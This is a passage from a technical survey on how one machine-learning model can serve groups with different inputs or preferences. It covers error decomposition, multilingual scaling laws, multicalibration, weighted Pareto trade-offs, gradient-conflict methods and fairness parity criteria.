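Noise is $R_k^*$, the error of the best possible prediction, which only new features can reduce. Bias is the loss from the gap between that best prediction and the model's typical prediction across many possible training sets. A more flexible model class can reduce it. Variance is the loss from predictions changing with the training set, and more data from the affected group reduces it. In the examples above, getting C wrong is bias for group 2, and guessing about black ice is mostly variance for the snowy city.

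The split is exact for squared loss. For yes-or-no decisions, variation between training sets can also reduce error, because a model that is usually wrong on an input is sometimes right by luck. The variance term is subtracted on such inputs.

The gap between two groups' expected errors can be split the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups' noise differs, no model can equalize their expected errors unless it gets new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. Closing the gap with the same features would therefore make at least one group's predictions worse than they need to be.

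The researchers estimated how much of a gap more data would close by training models on samples of different sizes and fitting the curve $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$ to each group's error. As the sample size $n$ grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, leaving $\delta$, the error that more data would not remove. They applied this to census records of 32,561 people, predicting whether each earned over $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates by 40%. The curves suggest that with unlimited data the gap in false-negative rates would level off at about 0.04, and the gap in false-positive rates at about 0.08.

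The false negatives suggested that the data lacked useful features. Among people in executive or managerial jobs who earned over $50,000, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. In other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs could help.

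A group's share of the data is a poor predictor of its error. In a second test, on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for White patients. In preliminary experiments, training a separate model for each group raised both groups' errors because each model had fewer examples to learn from, so groups that mostly agree can benefit from sharing a model.

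An output conflict can look like bias in this analysis, because a group-blind model's typical prediction must differ from the best prediction for at least one group. A developer who mistakes the conflict for bias might keep enlarging the model to no effect.

### Languages that share one model

Multilingual language models are a large real-world example of groups with different inputs. English and Swahili speakers agree on how a Swahili sentence should continue, but they need the model for different text. Researchers still find that adding languages to a fixed-size model eventually makes it worse at each one, an effect they call the curse of multilinguality.

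The largest study of this effect is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using more than 400 languages for training and 48 for evaluation. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $K$ languages, with $D$ tokens (word fragments) from each, they fitted the loss on one language as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

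The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last is the loss due to limited data. The fit gave $\phi = 0.11$, so each added language slightly increases the capacity needed. It also gave $\psi = -0.04$, so each language needs slightly less data of its own because it benefits from the others.

Suppose a developer wants to serve $r$ times as many languages without making performance worse on any of them. The middle term stays constant if the model grows by a factor of $r^{\phi/\alpha}$, and the last term stays constant if the data per language changes by a factor of $r^{\psi/\beta}$. For four times as many languages, the model has to be 1.4 times as large and the total data 2.74 times as large, which is 32% less data per language. Training compute is proportional to model size times total data, so it grows as $r^{0.97}$, or by a factor of 3.84 in this case.

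Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original compute, so sharing one model saves only about 4% of the training compute. The other savings are larger, since the developer needs a third less text in each language and runs one model 1.4 times the original size instead of keeping four.

These figures assume equal amounts of text in every language, which is hard to obtain for small languages. The study's Hindi and Swahili runs had to repeat the same text many times, with diminishing returns. A small language can therefore suffer from too little data as well as too little capacity, and enlarging the model addresses only the second problem. The law also comes from mixtures of at most 50 languages, so applying it to hundreds is an extrapolation.

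Training a model on a second language can help or hinder its learning of the first, depending on the pair. Longpre and colleagues compared how quickly a model learns a language alone and alongside a second one, with a positive score if the second helps and a negative score if it hinders. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Help was often one-sided, especially between unrelated languages.

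Three studies from 2026 examine whether capacity is really the cause:

- In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that read text as images, adding languages lowered performance on all five benchmarks even though data and compute per language stayed fixed. A larger model recovered the losses and did better than the smaller models on every benchmark. Languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as languages in new scripts, unlike in *ATLAS*, possibly because pixel models have no vocabulary of word fragments for languages to share.
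- *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) covers the rewriting of informal text in standard form. Performance was best with two or three languages and had fallen by about 40% at twelve, although the total data grew with each language. With the total fixed, the fall was 52%. The experiment cannot separate a shortage of parameters from interference between languages or insufficient training on each.
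- Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, study the lists of numbers, or vectors, with which a model represents meanings. They prove that the vectors need to lengthen only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of languages. As few as 30 extra numbers per vector would be enough for 7,000 languages.

The proof by Bafna and colleagues starts with one vector per concept, shared by all languages, and appends a short vector that identifies the language. Translations then stay close together, and every language has the same pattern of similarities between concepts. They conclude that the curse comes from data and training conditions, and its severity did depend on those conditions in their small experiments. The theorem shows that a good arrangement of vectors exists, but not how many parameters a network needs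 to map each language's words and grammar onto it, so it is compatible with the modest need for extra capacity reported in *ATLAS*. The result for pixel models also suggests that capacity matters in practice.

### Calibration under many reweightings

Enlarging the whole model is expensive. Multicalibration is a way to find and correct a model's errors on particular parts of the input. A predictor of probabilities is calibrated if, among all the inputs where it outputs $v$, the average outcome is also $v$. This is a weak requirement, since a predictor that always outputs the overall average meets it. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the same under many reweightings $h$ of the inputs:

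$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \mid f(X) = v\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

If $h(x)$ is the ratio of group $k$'s input distribution to the pooled one, the condition means that the predictor is calibrated for group $k$.

For example, suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 on kind A, 0.5 on B and 0.1 on C, for both groups. In an equal pool of the two groups, the average outcome is 0.5, so a predictor that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated on the pool. But the average is 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2, so this predictor is too low by 0.2 for group 1 and too high by 0.2 for group 2. Giving just two kinds the same prediction doesn't work either. For A and B, that prediction would have to be 0.77 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2, and the other pairs fail in the same way. The only predictor calibrated for both groups gives each kind its true probability, which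 is also the best predictor for everyone.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove a general version for squared loss and outcomes between 0 and 1. If $\mathcal{H}$ is rich enough and $f$ is close enough to multicalibrated, then for every group that differs from the pool only in its inputs,

$$R_k(f) \le R_k^* + 3\gamma.$$

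"Rich enough" means that multiplying any function in $\mathcal{H}$ by a group's ratio gives a function that is also in $\mathcal{H}$, and that some function in $\mathcal{H}$ improves on a constant prediction wherever a real improvement exists. "Close enough" means that the average squared violation is at most $\gamma^6/(256m^2)$, where $m$ is the number of distinct outputs the predictor has. For $\gamma = 0.05$ and ten outputs, that is about $6 \times 10^{-13}$. Even then, the bound allows an excess risk of 0.15, while always predicting 0.5 has an excess risk of at most 0.25. The theorem explains why multicalibration helps, but it gives no useful numerical guarantee at realistic precision.

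The usual algorithm is a form of boosting, which builds a predictor from many small corrections. In Ye and Li's *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the algorithm repeatedly finds the reweighting under which the current predictor is most biased and takes a small step to reduce that bias, stopping when the largest remaining bias is below a tolerance. Ye and Li show that this produces the best predictor in the class formed by sums of such corrections, which can be much larger than the individual corrections suggest. The method can therefore ease a capacity limit without retraining the original model. How well it works for a new group depends on whether the corrections can represent that group's ratio. Ye and Li also find that pushing calibration too far can raise overall risk, so the stopping point matters.

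*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method that Meta uses. The developer names the features that matter, such as age and country, and decision trees search for regions where predictions are biased. Training stops when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. In live tests, MCGrad beat Platt scaling, which fits one correction curve for all users, on 24 of 27 models. It also improved log loss on 88.7% of more than 120 other models. These results are averages over all users, so they show that the method rarely reduces overall accuracy, but they don't measure how close each group came to its lowest possible risk.

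*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples are necessary and sufficient to bring the calibration error below $\varepsilon$ for every group, apart from logarithmic factors. Plain calibration needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$. For an error of 0.01, multicalibration therefore needs about a million examples, and plain calibration about 10,000. The amount of data needed depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. If the number of groups is small and fixed, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples are enough for multicalibration too, because the learner can divide the inputs by the groups they belong to and predict the average outcome in each division.

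Small groups need far more examples because this measure, like the population-wide average described earlier, multiplies a group's error by its share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, keeping the bias within the group to 0.05 would require $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, which takes 8 billion examples at the worst-case rate. Collecting data from the group directly would take far fewer examples.

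Multicalibration cannot resolve an output conflict. If two groups meet the same inputs, a group-blind model has the same average prediction for both. In the comment example, group 1 wants 22% of comments removed and group 2 wants 10%, so no such model can be calibrated for both. Wu and colleagues extend the method to cases where outputs differ, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. Under it, no adjustment to the predictor's outputs alone would help any group much, but the predictor may still be far from what a group wants.

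### Telling the two cases apart

The clearest evidence of whether groups disagree about outputs comes from inputs that both groups judged, as in Chen and Lee's data. Without such inputs, a developer can train a separate model for each group and compare these with the shared model as capacity and data increase. If the groups differ only in their inputs, the shared model should eventually do as well as each separate model. If they want different outputs on inputs that both meet often, the shared model will remain worse than the separate model for at least one group.

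Neither method works when the groups' inputs do not overlap, as with the desert drivers who never meet black ice. A large model could then fit both groups' data perfectly whether or not the groups agree.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) studies this problem with methods from causal inference. Preference data for language models often come from people who write a prompt and then choose between two responses. A person's aim influences both the prompt and the choice, which makes it a confounder. For example, labellers testing helpfulness ask for assistance, while labellers testing harmlessness try to provoke bad behaviour. Predicting what the first group would prefer on the second group's prompts requires overlap, which means that people with each aim have some chance of judging every kind of prompt and response. The exact texts need not recur if the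 data cover every combination of the features that influence preferences.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the consequences on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They used synthetic labels added by an earlier team, which gave every pair of responses a judgement under both aims. They varied how often the labeller's aim matched the type of prompt, and trained reward models that received the aim as an input. When aim and prompt type always matched in training, accuracy was high on new examples of the same kind. On mismatched examples, such as a helpfulness judgement of a provocative prompt, it was just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. All three model designs failed in this way. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples, and designs that processed the text separately from the aim made better use of them.

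Tests on data similar to the training data can miss the problem. In another experiment, the correct preference depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. As the correlation between the two in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on data where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

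The missing judgements matter only when people with one aim start sending the other group's kind of prompt. A single model trained on the pooled data will apply the harmlessness labellers' standards to every provocative prompt, and the developer won't know whether the other users share those standards.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to labellers at random instead of relying on the prompts people happen to write. Randomly assigning even a small portion of the prompts can be informative. If 200 people from each group judge the same pair of responses, the difference between the groups' preference rates has a standard error of at most five percentage points. That is enough to detect a large disagreement on that pair, but covering many kinds of prompt would require more judgements.

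## Adding up the groups' losses and mapping the trade-offs

When no available model is best for every group, the developer's next step is to find out which compromises are possible. Multi-objective learning treats each group's excess risk as a separate objective and looks for all the Pareto-optimal models, so the developer can compare them before choosing one.

### Weighted sums and weighted maximums

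The usual search method is scalarization. The developer gives each group a weight $\lambda_k \ge 0$, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimizes one of two scores:

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathcal{E}_k(f) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_k\, \lambda_k\, \mathcal{E}_k(f).$$

One way to combine the groups' losses is to take a weighted sum. Another is to take the weighted maximum, or Tchebycheff scalarization, which counts only the group whose weighted excess risk is largest. Different weights can lead to different models.

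A weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal models altogether. Suppose a website has three comment filters to choose from:

| Filter | Excess risk, group 1 | Excess risk, group 2 | Sum, equal weights | Maximum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Lenient | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

All three filters are Pareto optimal, because switching between any two helps one group and hurts the other. The medium filter has a weighted sum of 0.12 whatever the weights are. The weighted sums of the other two add up to 0.22, so at least one of them is 0.11 or less. So minimizing the weighted sum never selects the medium filter. Minimizing the weighted maximum does select it when group 1's weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

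This happens because the attainable set is not convex. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. On a graph of the two excess risks, no filter lies on the line between the strict and lenient filters, and the medium filter lies just on the worse side of it, so minimizing a weighted sum of the risks can't select the medium filter.

Minimizing the weighted maximum can produce any Pareto-optimal model $f$ that has a positive excess risk for every group. If the developer sets each group's weight in proportion to $1/\mathcal{E}_k(f)$, the weighted excess risks of $f$ are all equal. A model with a lower maximum would then have a lower excess risk for every group, which is impossible if $f$ is Pareto optimal. The method also needs a rule for ties, because with equal weights, a filter with excess risks of 0.12 and 0.03 scores the same as one with 0.12 and 0.12.

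Using raw risk instead of excess risk doesn't change which model minimizes a weighted sum, but it can change which one minimizes a weighted maximum. Suppose the lowest possible risk is 0.30 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 2. The raw risks are then 0.32 and 0.25 for the strict filter, 0.42 and 0.17 for the medium one, and 0.50 and 0.07 for the lenient one. Group 1's risk is larger in every case, so minimizing the equal-weight maximum selects the strict filter, and group 2's risks have no effect on the choice. Wegel and colleagues scalarize excess risks for this reason. With equal weights, the maximum is the worst-group objective, which is also a fairness principle.

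### Choosing the weights

The outcome can depend on the weights. In the earlier example, removing the jokes has a lower weighted sum of losses than keeping every comment if group 1's weight is above one third.

Weighting groups by population share counts every person's errors equally if people see similar numbers of comments. With this weighting, the website keeps the jokes if group 1 makes up 20% of users. Pooled training instead weights each group by its share of the data, which may be quite different from its share of the population.

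If every group had equal weight, the website would remove the jokes. But the result would then depend on how the developer divides users into groups. Suppose group 2 consists of four communities with identical opinions. If the developer counts each community as a group, group 1's weight falls from one half to one fifth and the website keeps the jokes again, even though no user has changed their mind.

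The developer can also weight by stakes, multiplying each group's population share by the harm an error does to one of its members. With group 1 at 20% of users, removing the jokes is the better choice if an error harms a member of group 1 more than twice as much as a member of group 2. If the harm depends on the kind of error rather than on who suffers it, it belongs in the loss function. For example, a car that misses a patch of ice may kill someone in either city, while needless braking in dust mostly wastes time.

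If the aim is to reduce total harm, weighting each group by its share of the population, adjusted for how much its members have at stake, seems most defensible. Equal weights need a separate justification, such as the view that each language community deserves the same quality of service regardless of its size.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for using a weighted sum. Critch and Russell (2017) state it in *Servant of Many Masters* for an agent that acts on behalf of several people or organizations, called principals. If the principals agree about how likely each outcome is, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities. For a shared model, a group's utility can be the negative of its risk.

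The argument requires that the agent can choose between policies at random. By varying the odds, it can reach, on average, every point on the line between any two policies, so the attainable set is convex. If a policy is Pareto optimal, no attainable point is better for everyone. A straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two principals) then separates the attainable points from those that would be better for everyone, and its slope gives the weights.

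The blog post *Complete Class* gives a numerical example for one decision-maker who faces two possible worlds, and later applies the same argument to groups of people. If we replace the two worlds with two people, the three options are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) to them. No choice of weights gives the first option the highest weighted sum. A coin flip between the other two is worth 5.5 to each person on average, so the first option is no longer Pareto optimal once coin flips are allowed. Similarly, a coin flip between the strict and lenient filters gives each group an expected excess risk of 0.11, which is lower than the medium filter's 0.12.

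If the website runs the lottery by flipping a coin once and keeping the result, one group has an excess risk of 0.20. If it flips a coin for every comment, both groups have an excess risk close to 0.11, but the filter can treat identical comments differently. A developer who finds both options unacceptable has a reason to prefer the weighted maximum.

Lotteries are unnecessary if the loss is convex, as squared loss is, and the model class contains the average of any two of its models. For every group, the averaged model's risk is then no higher than the average of the two models' risks. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't meet the second condition.

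Harsanyi's argument also does not determine the weights. *Complete Class* acknowledges that the argument requires some weight on each person but not fair weights, so 0.99 for one group and 0.01 for another would satisfy it. The post replies that further considerations can push towards equal weights.

Equal weights, though, have no meaning until someone decides how to compare one group's loss with another's, because multiplying all of group 1's losses by ten has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by ten. Counting errors assumes that an error is equally bad for every group. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another blog post, suggests that trade and side payments could establish a common unit for comparing losses. If group 1 would pay more to remove the jokes than group 2 would accept for losing them, both could gain from a deal. But what people will pay depends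 on what they can afford, and a website can rarely arrange such payments.

### How much labelled data the trade-offs need

Even after choosing the weights, the developer has to estimate the groups' risks from data. Wegel and colleagues study how much data it takes to learn the best compromise for every choice of weights at once.

The compromise may need a richer model class than any single group does. In one experiment, each group's desired output is nearly constant across inputs, but the groups' input densities vary in opposite directions, with $p_1(x) = 1 + 0.7\sin(20x)$ and $p_2(x) = 2 - p_1(x)$. If group 1 always wants 1 and group 2 always wants 0, a constant predictor is perfect for either group alone. But the equal-weight compromise under squared loss is $p_1(x)/2$, which varies between 0.15 and 0.85, so a class of constant predictors can't represent it.

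For yes-or-no decisions with zero-one loss, the richer class is expensive. Let $d$ be its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Wegel and colleagues prove that learning all the weighted-sum trade-offs to within $\varepsilon$ takes, in the worst case, on the order of

$$\frac{K d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled examples. With five groups, $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 200,000, ignoring constants. The bound holds even if the learner already knows every group's best classifier and exact input distribution, and choosing adaptively which group to sample doesn't help either. Existing methods reach the same rate apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound is essentially tight.

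The earlier example of two biased coins shows why so much prior knowledge doesn't help. Even if the learner knows a group's best classifier, it doesn't know how strongly the group favors one label over another. It can learn that only from labels, which it may need for many kinds of input in every group.

Squared loss and cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting probabilities, avoid this problem. Both are Bregman losses, for which a group's best prediction $f_k(x)$ is the average of its labels at $x$ and so does record the strength of its opinion. For squared loss, the excess risk of a model $g$ is

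$$\mathcal{E}_k(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_k}\big[(g(x) - f_k(x))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no labels. Anyone who has a good estimate of $f_k$ can measure the excess risk of any model on unlabelled inputs. The pseudo-labelling algorithm does this in three steps:

1. Train a separate, simple model for each group on that group's labelled data.
2. Use each group's model to label a large number of unlabelled inputs from the same group.
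3. For each choice of weights, train a model from the richer class to minimize the weighted sum or weighted maximum on these artificial labels.

Suppose the developer collects the same number of unlabelled comments from each of two groups, and a certain kind of comment appears 300 times in group 1's sample and 100 times in group 2's. The simple models predict 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. With equal weights, the best output for these comments is 0.75, because group 1 meets them three times as often and its error on them therefore counts three times as much in the total. In ordinary semi-supervised learning, unlabelled inputs help only if their distribution carries information about the labels. Here they help even without such information, because they show how often each group meets each kind of comment.

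How much pseudo-labelling reduces the number of labels needed depends on the assumptions. Suppose there are two groups, the simple classes have VC dimension 10, the rich class has VC dimension 1,000, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Again ignoring constants, the standard guarantee for training the rich class directly needs 200,000 labelled examples. The general guarantee for pseudo-labelling needs the same number, $K d_{\text{simple}}/\varepsilon^4$, plus 200,000 unlabelled examples. Under that guarantee, pseudo-labelling needs fewer labels only if the rich class's VC dimension is more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ times that of the simple classes. For weighted sums under stronger conditions, which include a convex rich class, about 200 labels are enough ($K d_{\text{simple}}/\varepsilon$).

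In the waving-densities experiment, pseudo-labelling came close to the best compromise using few labels and 4,096 unlabelled inputs per group. Direct training needed about that many labelled examples to do as well.

Pseudo-labelling can fail badly with zero-one loss. Suppose 60% of group 1's judgements and 30% of group 2's favour removing a joke, both groups see jokes equally often, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. Keeping the joke gives group 1 an excess loss of 0.2, or 0.11 after weighting. Removing it gives group 2 an excess loss of 0.4, or 0.18 after weighting, so keeping it is better. But the artificial labels are just "remove" for group 1 and "keep" for group 2, so the algorithm removes the joke because group 1 has the larger weight. More data would not correct this mistake, but predicting probabilities would, because the weighted average probability of favouring removal is $0.55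 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.3 = 0.465$, which is below one half.

Estimating each group's needs before combining them can also help when the rich class is no larger than the simple ones. In *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) study linear prediction in which each group's output depends on just one of $d$ features. For a single group, a standard complexity penalty exploits this, and the squared error in the estimated coefficients grows only with $\log d$. But the best compromise can depend on all the features, because their correlations may differ between groups. With any penalty added directly to the weighted sum of the groups' losses, the worst-case error grows in proportion to $d$.

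### Conflicting gradients

Large models are trained in many small steps. Each step computes a gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Each group's loss has its own gradient, and two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the groups' gradients are $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their average is $(1, 0.5)$. A small step against the average lowers group 1's loss but raises group 2's, because the inner product of $g_2$ with the average is $-0.5$. Other directions would lower both losses, and several methods look for them:

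- Gradient surgery, or PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, as *MAdam* (2026) describes. Here $g_1$ becomes $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(0, 1)$. A step against their sum, $(1.5, 2.5)$, lowers both losses.
- The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are about 0.29 and 0.71, and a small step lowers both losses by the same amount.
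- Conflict-averse gradient descent, or CAGrad, stays close to the average gradient but picks the nearby direction that most helps the group that gains least.

*MAdam* points out that these methods are still weighted sums, with weights that change at every step. In the example, gradient surgery is equivalent to weighting $g_1$ by 1.33 and $g_2$ by 2.5. The methods also require more computation, since they generally need a separate gradient for each objective at every step. *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (2026) notes that for MGDA and its relatives, the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of objectives.

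The methods can't remove a real trade-off. Training eventually reaches a Pareto-critical point, where no small change lowers every loss. With two groups, the gradients there point in exactly opposite directions unless one of them is zero, so conflict at that stage shows that the model has reached a compromise. MGDA can stop at any such point, including one in a dent in the trade-off curve that a weighted sum would miss, but where it stops may have little to do with the weights the developer wanted.

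*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat more complex methods on popular benchmarks. Its analysis suggests that many of these methods work partly as regularization. Tuning the weights on the losses can help further. *AutoScale* (2025) compared many fixed weightings and found that the best ones kept the tasks' gradients similar in size and the training stable. Such weights are good for optimization but not necessarily fair to the groups.

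Conflict may also be less common in large models. *PiKE* (2025) reports that the gradients of different tasks often conflict in vision models and small language models but rarely do in large-scale language-model training, where they are usually aligned or nearly at right angles. This probably doesn't hold for groups that want different responses to the same prompt.

The most direct test is *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small transformer both to answer questions about coloured grids and to generate grids from descriptions, in 63 runs with seven ways of combining the gradients. No measure of the gradients' directions early in training reliably predicted the final trade-off. When they suppressed the conflict to varying degrees, the trade-off stayed about the same. Average accuracy over the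 two tasks was 0.814 for a plain sum, 0.820 for gradient surgery, 0.818 for CAGrad and 0.694 for MGDA.

MGDA probably scored low because it favors shorter gradients. If two gradients are at right angles and one is ten times shorter, MGDA gives the shorter one 99% of the weight. In these runs the gradient for generating grids was much shorter, so MGDA would have favored that task, although five of the seven methods, including the plain sum, mastered it. A group that the model already serves well could dominate training in the same way. But the experiment is tiny and its tasks hardly competed, so it is weak evidence about groups with strongly opposed preferences.

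The best evidence for conflict methods comes from such preferences. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a modified CAGrad to language models trained on opposing goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The original CAGrad can over-correct towards a goal the user gave little weight, so they cap each goal's weight in the correction at the user's chosen weight. If the user chose 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, the cap reduces the 0.7 to 0.2. They report consistently better trade-offs than existing methods in summarization and safety tests on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. They also prove that any point where the method settles is a stationary point of the user's weighted sum, where the sum's gradient is zero. The method therefore still works on the same weighted sum as plain training, though it may reach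 a better stationary point.

Two other papers criticize the older methods and offer replacements. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the older methods can even harm performance, and its own method matched or beat them on image tasks with mild conflict. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) argues that training stalls if every step that hurts an objective is refused. It proposes accepting a temporary loss on one preference in return for large gains for the dominant coalition. If the preferences belong to groups of people, a small group might bear many of those losses.

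As of late 2026, a weighted sum of the groups' losses with well-chosen weights remains a strong baseline. Methods designed to handle conflicts between those losses should have to beat it at the same weights. They are most worth trying when fine-tuning on opposed preferences.

### When the groups hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves a replacement for the theorem when they disagree, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) is a later version. In these papers, an agent makes a series of decisions for principals who have different utilities and different beliefs about what the agent will observe. A policy is Pareto optimal if, judged by each principal's own beliefs, no other policy is better for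 one principal without being worse for another.

Let $o$ be everything the agent has observed so far, and $P_j(o)$ the probability that principal $j$'s original beliefs gave to those observations, taking the agent's actions as given. With two principals, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses each action to maximize

$$w_1\, P_1(o)\, \mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2\, P_2(o)\, \mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o].$$

The agent thus judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs and shifts weight towards the principal whose beliefs predicted the observations better. If the principals share the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

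Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. No agent that keeps fixed weights after seeing the cake can give both an expected 27.

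The shift can become extreme over many observations. Suppose two towns share a road-clearing robot and start with equal weights. One expects ice on 60% of days and the other on 40%, and both treat the days as independent. If ice appears on 60 of the first 100 days, the first town's weight becomes about 3,300 times the second's ($1.5^{20}$).

The theorem concerns different predictions about the same observations. Groups that encounter different inputs, like drivers in snowy and desert cities, may agree on all the facts, so a difference in inputs alone is no reason to shift the weights.

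Critch doesn't present the result as a recommendation, and in an interview with Filan (2020) called it unfair to people who had mistaken beliefs when they agreed to the policy. They lose a little influence with each bad prediction, possibly for as long as the system runs, even though a town that misjudges the weather still needs clear roads. People with the resources to predict well gain that influence. *Complete Class* also calls the arrangement harsh, because people stake their share of control instead of money.

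The defence is that both sides agreed in advance, each expecting to gain. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, since people who can't agree on a shared system may build rival ones. But in the cake example, Alice and Bob expect to gain only because they disagree about the colour. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and the even split produces 40. An observer who thought both colours equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each.

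The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch would like institutions that govern a shared system to have ways to exchange information, so that none loses influence merely because it knew less at the start.

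## Fairness requirements: equal error rates and protection of the worst-off group

Minimizing a weighted sum of the groups' losses can leave one group with most of the errors if that keeps the total low. To limit this, some fairness requirements require a model to have the same error rate in every group, while others require it to serve the worst-off group as well as possible.

### Parity requirements and how training enforces them

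The simplest parity requirement is equal error, which means that the model makes the wrong decision equally often for every group. It treats all mistakes alike, although they may do different kinds of harm. A comment filter makes a false positive when it removes a comment that should have stayed, and a false negative when it keeps one that should have gone. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition called equalized odds, which makes each of these rates equal across groups. If $\hat Y$ is the model's decision, $Y$ the correct one and $G$ the group, it requires

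$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 1, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 2, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

The condition for $y = 0$ equalizes false-positive rates, and the one for $y = 1$ equalizes false-negative rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for $y = 1$. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups.

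Hardt and colleagues offered these conditions as alternatives to demographic parity, which requires positive decisions to be equally common in every group. Demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor if the outcome is more common in one group than in another. It also allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group.

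Training can enforce parity by putting a price $\lambda$ on violating it. Suppose group $k$ supplies a share $s_k$ of the data and group 2 has the higher error. To enforce equal error, training minimizes

$$s_1 R_1 + s_2 R_2 + \lambda (R_2 - R_1) = (s_1 - \lambda) R_1 + (s_2 + \lambda) R_2,$$

and $\lambda$ rises for as long as group 2's error stays higher. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats this as a game in which one player trains the best classifier at the current prices and the other raises the price of any requirement that the classifier violates. Each round is ordinary training with a cost on each possible mistake. For equal false-positive rates, the price changes only the costs on examples whose correct label is negative. The result is a lottery over classifiers. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the approach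 to decisions with more than two options.

Hardt and colleagues instead adjust a finished model, changing some of its decisions at rates that depend on the person's group. Their method therefore requires the person's group as an input for every decision.

### Whose labels count as correct

Equal error and equalized odds both compare the model's decisions with $Y$. Hardt and colleagues treat $Y$ as the true outcome, which makes sense when $Y$ records whether a borrower repaid. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) explicitly limits its method to problems where discrimination has not affected the training labels. Neither assumption covers the case where groups sincerely disagree about the right output.

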